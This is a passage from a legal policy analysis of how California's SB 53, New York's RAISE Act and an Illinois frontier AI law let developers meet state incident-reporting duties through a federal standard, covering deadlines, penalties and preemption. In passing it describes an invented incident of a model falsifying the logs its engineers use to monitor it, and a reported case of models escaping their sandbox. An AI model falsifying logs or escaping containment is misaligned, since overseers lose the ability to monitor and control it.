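That 72-hour deadline would apply to dangers the evaluator finds in an assessment, while New York's applies to incidents that have already happened. The 72 hours would also start only when the assessment ended, which might be weeks after the first worrying result.

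Bot Mutiny does not mention an incident-reporting requirement in the draft. If there is none, the draft would fail the reporting condition in all three states. Adding a reporting duty like New York's would probably be enough for California and New York. In Illinois, an official would still have to decide whether the evaluations counted as audits of a company's risk assessments and incident reporting.

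Much of the criticism concerned the power to block models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The comparison with the FRONTIER Act is fair on this point, because that bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would make the government prove the danger to a court before acting.

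The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Until Anthropic does, it is unclear how much of the three state laws would remain for a federal standard to replace.

### Whether SB 53 should be the federal standard

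Congress could also copy SB 53, which served as the template for the New York and Illinois laws. That would satisfy California, since the federal duty would be identical to the state's. It would fail in New York because SB 53 allows 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. It would fail in Illinois because that state requires both the 72-hour deadline and audits, and SB 53 has neither.

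ARI argued in November 2025, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, that the law is a good first step for a state but lacks four things a national law needs:

- **Verification.** No one systematically checks whether companies keep their published commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A company could publish a framework that promised almost nothing, or drop a promise by publishing a new version.
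- **Updating.** California's legislature can amend the law fairly easily, but Congress often takes years, so a federal agency would need power to change the definitions and requirements.
- **Emergency response.** If a company discovers that a model already in use poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk.

On the other side of the argument, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A company that must publish its safety practices and follow them can improve them without waiting for a regulator. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones close to industry practice had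 become law. It suggested that these state efforts could provide a blueprint for Congress.

Bailey's argument is strong against a statute that fixes technical safety measures for years, but weaker against ARI's proposal, which would have an agency write and revise the standards. It also has little bearing on audits, since an auditor can check whether a company kept its commitments without deciding what they should be. The two sides disagree most about whether a federal agency could write good safety standards now. There isn't much evidence either way, because no American agency has tried to write binding ones for frontier models.

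ARI presented New York's 2025 bill as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards, but New York later replaced that version with California's approach. Illinois then added the audits that ARI wanted. The FRONTIER Act has a provision for each of the four gaps, although it allows the computing threshold to be raised but not lowered.

Whether SB 53 is good enough for the whole country depends on whether Congress also replaces state laws. If it became a national minimum, it would do some good, and states that wanted audits or faster reports could add them. ARI has the better argument if SB 53 would replace state laws, because that would remove Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline and prevent California from adopting the independent testing its governor now recommends.

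## Using the federal route as a developer, and the penalties for failing it

If a state designates a federal standard, each developer will have to decide whether to use it in that state. A declaration of intent in California has no effect in New York or Illinois.

### Before declaring

The developer should first read the designation to find out which version of the federal document the state designated, and whether the designation covers the whole document or only the part on incident reporting. A developer that declares its intent becomes answerable to the state for whatever the state designated.

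Summaries of these laws are a poor substitute for the legal texts. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) states that New York's law applies only above $100 million in computing costs and sets a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk, but neither figure is in the current New York text.

Any frontier developer can declare, whatever its size. California and New York prescribe no form for the declaration, while Illinois requires developers to follow the process on the agency's website. None of the laws has a waiting period or a procedure for refusing a declaration, so the relief appears to start as soon as the developer declares.

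The texts do not address a declaration made during an incident. A company might realise that it is about to miss New York's 72-hour deadline and declare for a federal standard that allows a few hours more. The clause applies to a developer that "intends to comply" through the federal standard, which suggests that a declaration can't excuse a deadline already missed. The effect is less clear if the state deadline is still running. The company would gain little either way, because a qualifying standard must be about as strict as the state's. New York's office could settle the matter with a regulation limiting each declaration to incidents discovered after the declaration is made.

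### Copying New York

Once it has declared, the developer reports incidents to the federal agency as the federal standard requires. New York requires the developer to send a copy to the state office "concurrently", which leaves no grace period, so the easiest way to comply is to send both at once.

It is unclear which federal reports the developer must copy to New York. The New York State Senate text covers "any critical safety incident reports" that the federal standard requires, and "critical safety incident" is a defined term. If the federal standard also required developers to report model weight thefts that harmed nobody, New York would not be entitled to those reports on a literal reading.

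Sending everything is the cautious choice, but it carries a small risk of public disclosure. New York exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its freedom of information law, and a report about some other event might not qualify. A developer could ask the office about this before sending one.

### Revoking

A developer can revoke its declaration at any time without giving a reason. But New York's 72 hours to report an incident run from when the developer determined that the incident had occurred or learned the relevant facts, not from the revocation. A developer that revoked four days into an incident might already be late with its state report. Developers should therefore either revoke when they have no incident to report or file the state report along with the revocation.

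A developer that revokes remains liable for earlier failures, since nothing in the three laws excuses past violations. The wording leaves some doubt about later failures too. All three laws limit the relief with the words "until the frontier developer declares the revocation", but they put no such limit on the sentence that makes a federal failure a state violation. Under a literal reading, a company that revoked in June could break state law by missing a federal deadline in September, when it no longer had any relief. A court would almost certainly reject that result, but a careful developer might still ask the agency to confirm in writing that the revocation ended both the relief and the state liability for later federal failures.

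The state can also end the arrangement by withdrawing its designation of the federal standard. The Illinois General Assembly text leaves it unclear whether a developer's relief then ends too, so it is safer for a developer to revoke its declaration and return to the state's rules on the day the agency drops the standard from its list.

This could be difficult for a company that had relied on federal audits from 2028 onwards. It would need an auditor who met the Illinois requirements, and the act gives it no transition period.

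### An invented incident in March 2027

In this invented example, engineers at a large frontier developer discover at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that a frontier model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. The company was using the model internally, not testing it for deception. This is a critical safety incident because the facts support a reasonable belief that the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is in immediate danger.

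With no federal standard in the picture, the company has these deadlines:

| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |
| New York | The office within the Department of Financial Services | 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois | The state agency and the Attorney General | 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |

California's deadline assumes that the company "discovered" the incident on 1 March. If it spent the week investigating and confirmed the incident on Friday 5 March, it could argue that it had until 20 March. Few lawyers would advise relying on that argument, because the report is so short.

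If the engineers had also realised at 09:00 that lives were at imminent risk, the company would have had to alert an appropriate authority by 09:00 on Tuesday. One call might satisfy all three laws, because each requires disclosure to "an authority" appropriate to the incident and none requires that authority to belong to its own state.

Now suppose that a binding federal rule requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief. California and New York have designated it, and the company has declared its intent in both. Illinois has not designated it because it requires no audits. The company must now file the following:

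| Recipient | What the company sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Incident report under the federal rule | By 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |
| New York's office | Copy of the federal report | At the same time as the federal report |
| Illinois agency | Illinois incident report | By 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois Attorney General | The same Illinois report | By 09:00 on Thursday 4 March |
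| California's Office of Emergency Services | No incident report | Not applicable |

The Illinois report can reuse text from the federal one. If, after the incident, the company assesses the catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, it must also include that assessment in its next regular summary to all three states.

The federal route saves very little work here, because it only reduces the number of recipients the company reports to from five to four. If the federal standard were voluntary guidance, a company that ignored it would also report to four, so using the federal route would save nothing.

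The company avoids one short form in California, where it would otherwise have had 12 more days to file. In New York it saves almost no work, because the office still receives a report. A developer that only wants to save effort could skip the declarations and send each state its federal report, after checking that the report contains what that state requires.

### The risk of a stricter federal rule

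A company that declares its intent to follow a federal standard can break state law by missing the federal deadline, even if it meets the state's own. If the designated federal rule in the example instead required a report within 24 hours of a reasonable belief, the federal report would be due at 09:00 on Tuesday 2 March. A company that sent it at 09:00 on Wednesday, 48 hours after learning the facts, and copied New York would be a day late under the federal rule but within New York's own deadline.

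At that point New York's own deadline is still a day away and California's is 13 days away. But the company has already violated both state laws, because each makes failing to meet the designated standard a violation.

The table below compares this with what would have happened if the company had not declared and had sent the same report to both states on Wednesday. It also shows what would have happened if the 24-hour standard had been only voluntary guidance.

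| Federal standard | Declared in both states? | Federal violation? | State violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | No | Yes | No |
| Binding rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, in both |
| Voluntary guidance | No | No | No |
| Voluntary guidance | Yes | No | Yes, in both |

Even if the company had also reported directly to the states, it would still have violated their laws, because the clause makes no exception for a developer that met the state's own deadline. But direct reports could affect whether it has to pay a penalty.

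In California and New York, the federal route relieves a developer only of the state's incident reporting duties, but the developer violates state law if it fails to meet any of the standards in the designated "law, regulation, or guidance document". Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without displacing the state laws, and California designated the whole act. One of the largest developers declares its intent to use the federal route and reports every incident on time, but fails to hire the licensed verifier that the federal act requires. On a literal reading, it has violated SB 53, even though SB 53 itself doesn't require verification.

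A court might avoid this result by limiting the violation to the federal incident-reporting rules, because the developer declares only that it will use the federal standard to comply with the state's incident-reporting rules. The state can prevent the dispute by designating only the reporting sections of a federal law, and a developer would be wise to ask for that before making its declaration.

Declaring can also expand the kinds of incident the state can act on. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If a federal rule covered any loss of control, a company that declared its intent to comply and then concealed such an attack would violate both that rule and SB 53.

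SB 53's exclusion applies only to deception of the developer during a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

### Who can seek penalties, and how much

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, so neither a victim of an incident nor a competitor could seek a penalty for a late report.

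| State | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois | $1 million | $3 million |

The size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation was. A report sent an hour late carries the same maximum penalty as one never sent, but the actual penalty should be much smaller. None of the laws has a provision making each day of delay a separate violation.

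Agencies and employees, as well as the attorneys general, can enforce parts of these laws. After a hearing, New York's office and the Illinois agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for lacking a current disclosure statement or failing to correct false information in one. In California, employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Neither the fines nor these lawsuits apply to late incident reports.

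New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, according to a summary by IRMI, which publishes information on risk and insurance. That argument would rarely help with a missed reporting deadline, because the penalty is for failing to report an incident, not for causing it.

The penalties are small for large frontier developers. If all three states imposed the maximum for a first violation, the total would be $3 million, less than 0.6 percent of any such developer's yearly revenue. A developer would probably worry more about an investigation and the publicity around it.

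Smaller frontier developers do not face these penalties, because the penalty sections apply only to "a large frontier developer". If a smaller developer missed a designated federal deadline, it would violate the state law but owe no civil penalty under it.

An attorney general might then turn to more general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets the attorney general seek court orders against unlawful business practices, and New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop repeated illegal conduct by a business. All three AI laws preserve existing remedies. A small developer could argue that the legislature deliberately spared companies like it, and it is hard to predict which side would win.

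The attorneys general in California and New York have already shown an interest in frontier AI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that Rob Bonta had served the subpoena on 29 September, as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. His department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. SB 53 did not require a report of that incident, so the investigation presumably concerns something other than a failure to report it. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes.

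### Whether a missed federal deadline leads to a penalty

Even for a large developer, a violation does not automatically lead to a penalty. The penalty sections do not cover every violation of the act. They cover a large developer that does one of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a document that the act requires;
- makes a prohibited misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework;
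- fails to report an incident as a particular section requires;
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework;
- in Illinois only, fails to have the required audit.

The list does not explicitly include missing a designated federal deadline, so an attorney general would have to show that a missed deadline fits one of these descriptions.

#### Treating the late federal report as a listed failure

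California penalizes a developer for failing to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13", and New York uses the same wording but refers to section 1422. Each section also contains the state's interoperability clause. An attorney general could therefore argue that once a developer has declared its intent to use the federal route, the section requires it to report by the federal deadline, and that a late federal report can be penalized.

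The company would reply that only one provision in the section requires incident reports, and that it met that provision's deadline. Courts often read penalty provisions narrowly, which would help the company. But the penalty sections refer to the whole section, not just the part with the state deadline, and SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally. The legislatures presumably intended some consequence when they made failing to meet the federal standard a violation. The attorneys general in both states seem to have the somewhat better argument.

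This argument doesn't work in Illinois. The Illinois penalty section covers a failure to report "as required by Section 15" and does not mention section 17, which contains the interoperability clause. Suppose Illinois designated a 24-hour federal rule, and a company missed that deadline but sent both Illinois reports within 72 hours. It would have violated the act without committing any of the failures listed in the penalty section.

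#### Returning to the state duty

In all three states, an attorney general can also rely on the state's own reporting duty. A developer is relieved of that duty only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, so the state duty applies again to any report that misses the federal deadline.

In the 24-hour example, the company can still send California a direct report by 16 March. If it relies on its late federal report and sends California nothing, it will have broken SB 53's own reporting requirement, and the attorney general can seek a penalty without having to win the argument about the federal deadline. In New York, the copy the company sent on Wednesday probably satisfies the state duty, since it reached the office within 72 hours, provided it contained what New York requires.

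A company that misses a federal deadline should therefore immediately report directly to every state where it was relying on the federal standard. This may not be enough if the federal and state deadlines are the same. For example, if the federal rule allowed 72 hours, as New York's does, and the company reported after 80, a direct report to New York would be eight hours late, but one to California would still be on time.

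New York can also penalize a company that sends its federal report on time but forgets the copy, because failing to transmit a document the act requires is grounds for a penalty.

#### Breaking a promise in the framework

A developer can be penalized for failing to meet a federal standard if the failure also breaches its own framework, which must cover its response to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises in its framework to notify the federal agency within 24 hours but takes 48, it has not followed the framework. In Illinois, this would fill the gap left by the reference to section 15 once the framework duty starts in 2028.

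Companies can reduce this risk by describing their reporting process in general terms. That is harder in New York, where a company must explain "in detail" in its framework how it handles incidents.

Some failures to meet federal requirements would still carry no penalty under SB 53. If a company fails to hire a verifier that a designated federal law requires, that is not a failure to report an incident, and California has no verification duty of its own that could apply again in place of the federal one. California could call the failure a violation, but it could not collect a penalty unless the company's framework had promised to use a verifier.

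### Enforcing a rule that federal authorities ignore

McDonald Hopkins noted that the Illinois clause could let the state's attorney general enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. California and New York have nearly the same sentence, so the point applies there too. Collecting a penalty this way may be hardest in Illinois, because its list refers only to reports under section 15.

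Suppose a designated federal rule requires reports within 72 hours, but the federal agency announces, without changing the rule, that it will not pursue anybody who reports within a week. A company that has declared its intent in California then reports on day five. SB 53 requires the company to meet the federal standard even if no federal official objects to a late report, so California's attorney general could sue, assuming that federal law allows a state to do this.

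The company would have a better defence if the rule itself allowed extensions and the agency had granted one, because it would then have met the standard. The case would be harder if the agency announced that it interpreted "reasonable belief" to mean confirmation. A state court would then have to interpret a federal rule and decide how much weight to give the agency's view.

Without state enforcement of this kind, a company could declare that it would follow a strict federal rule the federal government didn't intend to enforce, and then ignore the rule with no penalty from either government.

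Developers choose the federal route and can leave it, which weakens two objections to states enforcing the federal rule. One is that three attorneys general could interpret the same rule in three different ways. The other is that the federal agency might have good reasons for leniency, such as wanting companies to report early mistakes candidly. Both would be serious if the states imposed the federal rule on developers. But a company that thinks California is enforcing the rule too harshly can revoke its declaration and return to the 15-day deadline. The state would then get its own reports again, so it would lose little.

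Detecting a failure is harder. New York receives copies, and its office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, but a copy may not show that the report was late. New York's own form asks for the date of the incident but not the date when the company first had a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The attorney general might need to investigate to establish that date unless the federal form asked for it.

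California and Illinois receive no copies, so they would have to rely on a whistleblower, a subpoena or information from the federal agency. An agency that had stopped enforcing its rule might be slow to help. Even if New York shared its copies, they would cover only incidents that a company had reported.

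## Judging whether the clause protects state laws from federal preemption

Morrison Foerster argues that the interoperability clause makes future federal law less likely to preempt the three state laws. This is probably true for some federal laws, but not for the kind Congress seems most likely to pass. One sentence of the clause could also give a challenger a new argument against the states.

### Three ways federal law displaces state law

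Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law. The Supreme Court recognises three ways this can happen.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly overrides certain state laws. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general wanted to use their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. The Supreme Court ruled that the act barred them from doing so, because rules about advertising fares relate to rates.

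Field preemption occurs when federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, even rules that agree with it. *United States v. Locke* (2000) is unusually relevant to the AI laws because it involved incident reports. Washington State required operators of oil tankers to report collisions and near misses. The Coast Guard had its own rules on reporting marine accidents, and the Court held that Congress meant those rules to be the only source of a vessel's reporting duties on the matters they covered. The Court struck down Washington's reporting rule, along with its rules on crew training and language skills.

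Conflict preemption occurs when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. Honda could have fitted an airbag and still obeyed the federal rule, but the Supreme Court held that a state duty to fit one would defeat the purpose of giving manufacturers that choice.

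Lawyers call field and conflict preemption "implied", because a court infers them from what the federal law does.

### Morrison Foerster's argument

In its September 2026 alert, Morrison Foerster calls the clause a possible "safety valve" against implied preemption. The argument has three steps, and the alert leaves the first unstated:

1. Conflict preemption requires a real conflict between state and federal law.
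2. The clause lets a developer satisfy the state by following the federal rule.
3. A court is therefore less likely to find that a future federal law impliedly preempts the state laws.

The firm says the clause "may" help, but only where Congress has not expressly preempted the state laws.

#### Whether an equivalent federal rule would conflict at all

Courts generally look for a real conflict between state and federal law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute people who had used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they started jobs. Federal law covered much of the same conduct, but the Court said the overlap alone did not preempt the prosecutions.

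The clause can remove little conflict between state and federal law, because a federal rule must be about as strict as the state's to qualify. This weakens the argument that the clause protects state laws from preemption. Suppose a federal rule requires reports within 72 hours. A developer that meets it can send the same report to California well within the state's 15-day deadline, so the two laws would not conflict even without the clause.

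Suppose the federal rule allows 30 days because Congress wanted companies to investigate before they report. A challenger could argue, as Honda did, that California's shorter deadline defeats a deliberate federal choice. The conflict is plausible, but the clause can't remove it, because a 30-day rule does not qualify for designation.

An equivalent federal rule could still cause a conflict if Congress wanted companies to follow only one set of rules. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Court struck down Illinois licensing rules meant to protect workers who handled hazardous waste. States needed federal approval for their own workplace safety rules on subjects that a federal standard already covered, and Illinois had not obtained it. Four justices reasoned that Congress wanted employers to face a single set of rules, so even a compatible state rule conflicted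 with that goal.

If a federal AI law had a similar purpose, a state could reply that its clause lets developers follow one set of rules. This is the best legal use of the clause. Its weakness is that state officials judge the federal rules, whereas in *Gade* federal officials decided whether the state's rules were good enough. A challenger could say that this reverses federal supremacy. The state would answer that a designation only determines what satisfies state law and does not limit the federal government.

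The clause could also resolve a conflict over secrecy. A federal law might require developers to report incidents to a federal agency and forbid them to tell anyone else, including the states. Developers could not then obey both that law and a state's reporting rule. California and Illinois could resolve the conflict by designating the federal law, if it met their other conditions, because neither requires that the state itself receive a report. New York could not, because developers there would still have to send the state a copy of the report.

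#### Whether developers can count on the relief

The relief depends on a state agency, which in California and New York may take months to designate a rule or refuse to designate one. If a federal law took effect in June and California finished its regulation the following March, the clause would not protect a developer that the state sued in between. Illinois is in a better position on this point because its agency must designate a qualifying standard.

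The possibility of designation may still help a state defend its law against a challenge brought before any enforcement. In *Rice v. Norman Williams Co.* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a hypothetical conflict was not enough to defeat a state law in such a challenge. California could argue that its agency might yet designate the federal rule and avoid the conflict. That argument would be much weaker if the agency had already refused.

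In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting, which is a bigger problem. Suppose Congress required developers to give their safety plans to a federal agency in confidence, and a company argued that publishing a frontier AI framework would defeat the purpose of that law. Neither state could rely on its clause in response. Illinois would have a stronger defense because its clause can also cover frameworks. But a court can usually set aside one duty and leave the rest in force, so a successful challenge to incident reporting would not necessarily threaten the frameworks in any of the three states.

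#### Express and field preemption

The clause does not help against a federal law that occupies the field, because such a law preempts even state rules that match the federal ones. Washington State, for example, could not have saved its tanker reporting requirement by showing that it resembled the Coast Guard's.

The clause also does not help if Congress expressly bars state laws on a whole subject, as the FRONTIER Act would for incident reporting. But Congress sometimes bars only state laws that conflict with the federal one, and the court must then decide whether a conflict exists.

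| What the federal law does | Whether the clause helps the states |
|---|---|
| Bars state laws on frontier AI incident reporting | No |
| Occupies the field | No |
| Bars only state laws that conflict with it | Possibly, if the states can designate the federal standard |
| Is silent on state laws and at least as strict | Somewhat, mainly if Congress wanted a single set of rules |
| Is silent on state laws and weaker | No, because the states can't designate it |
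| Expressly preserves state laws | The states hardly need it |

A federal law that bars only conflicting state laws is a realistic possibility. According to a June commentary from WLF (2026), a legal foundation, President Trump has told the FCC to consider a reporting standard of this type, and a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would also displace only conflicting state laws. If California designated such a standard, the state could argue that its law no longer conflicted with the federal standard. Morrison Foerster's argument is strongest in cases like this, which are fairly few.

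### When a state punishes a federal failure

All three clauses make a developer's failure to meet the designated federal standard a violation of state law. This raises a separate problem, because a state attorney general would in effect be enforcing a federal rule.

#### The case for the states

*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) is the states' best precedent. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed, and she sued the manufacturer under Florida law. A federal statute barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that were "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. All nine justices agreed that a state could still provide a remedy for the breach of a state duty that matched a federal one, since the remedy gave the manufacturer another reason to comply but did not add a requirement.

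This reasoning applies fairly well to a late incident report. California has its own duty to report, and its penalty requires a developer to do only what the federal rule already requires. But the statute in *Medtronic* left room for matching state duties, and another federal law might not. The case was also about compensation for an injured patient, which state law has provided for centuries, while civil penalties for late reports on frontier models are new.

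#### The case against the states

*Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) is a less favorable precedent for the states. Patients claimed that bone screws in their spines had injured them, and that a consulting company had helped get the screws onto the market by lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Court held that federal law preempted their state claims because policing fraud against a federal agency is a federal matter and the FDA needed freedom to choose how to respond. State lawsuits might also have led applicants to send the agency large amounts of unnecessary information. The claims depended entirely on duties that federal law had created, and the federal statute generally allowed only the federal government to enforce it.

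In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for certain immigrants not to carry federal registration documents. Arizona argued that it was only applying the federal standard. The Court replied that the federal government had occupied the field of registration, and that the law would have let Arizona prosecute people even when federal officials thought doing so would harm federal policy. The second objection also applies if California sues over a late federal report that the federal agency has decided to overlook.

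*Kansas v. Garcia* partly supports the states. The Court said that federal laws override state laws, but the enforcement preferences of federal officials do not. An agency's informal decision to ignore late reports would probably not block a state suit by itself. A statute that let the agency reduce penalties to encourage candid reporting would be different, because the leniency would be part of the federal law.

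#### Whether the developer's choice matters

Unlike the defendants in *Buckman* and *Arizona*, the developers would have chosen the federal route. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court let customers sue an airline for breaking the terms of its frequent flyer programme, even though federal law barred states from regulating airline services. The airline had set those terms itself, so the state was only holding it to its promise. A state could similarly argue that enforcing a declaration of intent only holds the developer to its promise.

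The comparison is imperfect because a statute fixes the consequences of a declaration and the state itself collects the penalty. The developer also can't waive the federal government's interests. If the Justice Department sued to stop California from enforcing a federal rule, it could argue that no company had the power to consent for the federal government.

#### Facts that would decide a case

| Question | Better for the state | Worse for the state |
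|---|---|---|
| Who may enforce the federal rule? | The statute preserves state remedies | Only the federal government |
| Does the state have a similar duty of its own? | Yes, such as reporting an incident | No, such as hiring a licensed verifier |
| What did the developer do wrong? | Reported late or not at all | Misled the federal agency |
| Can the federal agency excuse the failure? | The statute gives it no such power | The statute lets it weigh each case |
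| Is the standard binding under federal law? | No, it is voluntary guidance | Yes |

Under these tests, the states should usually win a case about a late report if the federal law does not reserve enforcement to the federal government. A stricter federal deadline would make the case harder to win. If a developer misses a 24-hour federal deadline but meets New York's 72-hour deadline, the violation depends entirely on the federal rule, as the claims in *Buckman* did. A suit over a missing verifier would be harder still in California, which has no verification duty of its own.

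State laws that rely on voluntary federal guidance are less likely to be preempted, because the states are not enforcing a federal obligation. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not prevent a state lawsuit over a missing guard. To establish preemption, a developer would need to show that a federal agency kept its guidance voluntary as a considered policy that state penalties would undermine, rather than because it lacked the power or evidence to make the guidance mandatory.

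If a court struck down only this sentence of the clause, a company that sent no federal report would still owe the state one, and the attorney general could enforce that duty without mentioning federal law.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration has been trying to stop state AI laws without waiting for Congress. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It relies on lawsuits, funding conditions, agency action and a request to Congress. An order directing federal agencies does not displace state law by itself.

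| What the order required | Deadline | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 22 June |
| A notice tying some broadband money to state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 22 June |
| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter truthful AI output | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July; comments due by 31 July |
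| An FCC proceeding on a federal reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list on 22 June |
| A proposed law for Congress | None | Framework published in March |

Axios reported in April that the agencies had missed all three March deadlines (*Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, wrote in the WLF commentary that the list and the broadband notice were still missing on 22 June.

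#### What the order could do to the three acts

The order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but it requires the Commerce Department's list to include laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution. The three frontier acts consist largely of disclosure and reporting duties, so an official who thought those duties unconstitutional could list them too.

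A listing would not invalidate a state law, but the state would lose access to some broadband funds, as far as federal law allows. Agencies must also consider whether to award other grants only to states that agree not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. If California accepted such an agreement, SB 53 would remain law but the state could not enforce it during that period, and the interoperability clause would not prevent this.

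The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that created the task force, lists preemption by "existing Federal regulations" among the grounds for suing states. That ground looks weak against the three acts because no federal regulation yet governs the catastrophic risks of frontier models, so the state laws have very little to conflict with.

The memo also mentions unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce. The Institute for Law & AI reads the order as pointing to the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork and rejected the argument that effects outside the state nearly always make a state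 law unconstitutional. The interoperability clause has little bearing on these cases because the doctrine doesn't depend on a federal standard.

A federal agency could preempt the state laws by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to do so. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned an FCC attempt to override state limits on city-owned broadband networks. To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would have to find authority over AI models in a statute about communications, which seems harder than finding authority over broadband.

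The FTC's proposed statement faces a similar objection. The FTC (2026) says that a law like Colorado's is impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The statement concerns laws that make companies alter their models' outputs, so it has little to do with incident reports even if the FTC is right.

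#### The lawsuits so far

No one appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026, and there is no known suit against the Illinois act. The Justice Department has instead supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in suits against other state laws.

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, and the department moved to join the case two weeks later. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Its announcement of the case centred on that claim, so it gives little idea of how a preemption claim would fare. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a planned request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Jung credits the new task force with this result, but the department had not confirmed to Axios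 that the case was part of the task force's work.

In August, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Such a statement lets the government give its view without joining the case. The department created another AI task force in November, but that one is meant to coordinate enforcement against the misuse of AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

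The more immediate danger to the three acts is xAI's suit against AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. xAI argues that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment. A court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could undermine the transparency duties in all three frontier acts. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) also treats California as an early test of such laws.

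The clause would help little against a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment limits what a state can compel companies to say whether or not a federal rule exists. The published frameworks and transparency reports are probably more vulnerable to such a challenge than incident reports, which go to the government in confidence.

The campaign does not seem to have discouraged the states. Six months after the order, state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois act, told the Associated Press that her state was "pretty independent".

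### Whether the clause answers the demand for one national rule

Supporters of the clause say it removes duplicate work and so weakens the practical case for preemption. Morrison Foerster thinks it may also influence whether Congress includes an express preemption provision in a future law. Congress has less reason to preempt state laws if the states will voluntarily accept a strong federal rule.

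The similarity of the three laws adds to this argument. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws have effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models operate in these states and across the country.

In its order, the administration objects to a patchwork of 50 state regimes, which it says is especially hard on start-ups. NetChoice, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint about a "fractured regulatory morass" when it backed xAI against Colorado. The start-up objection is weak against the frontier acts because they place their heaviest duties on large developers. There are also only three of these acts so far, although more states may follow.

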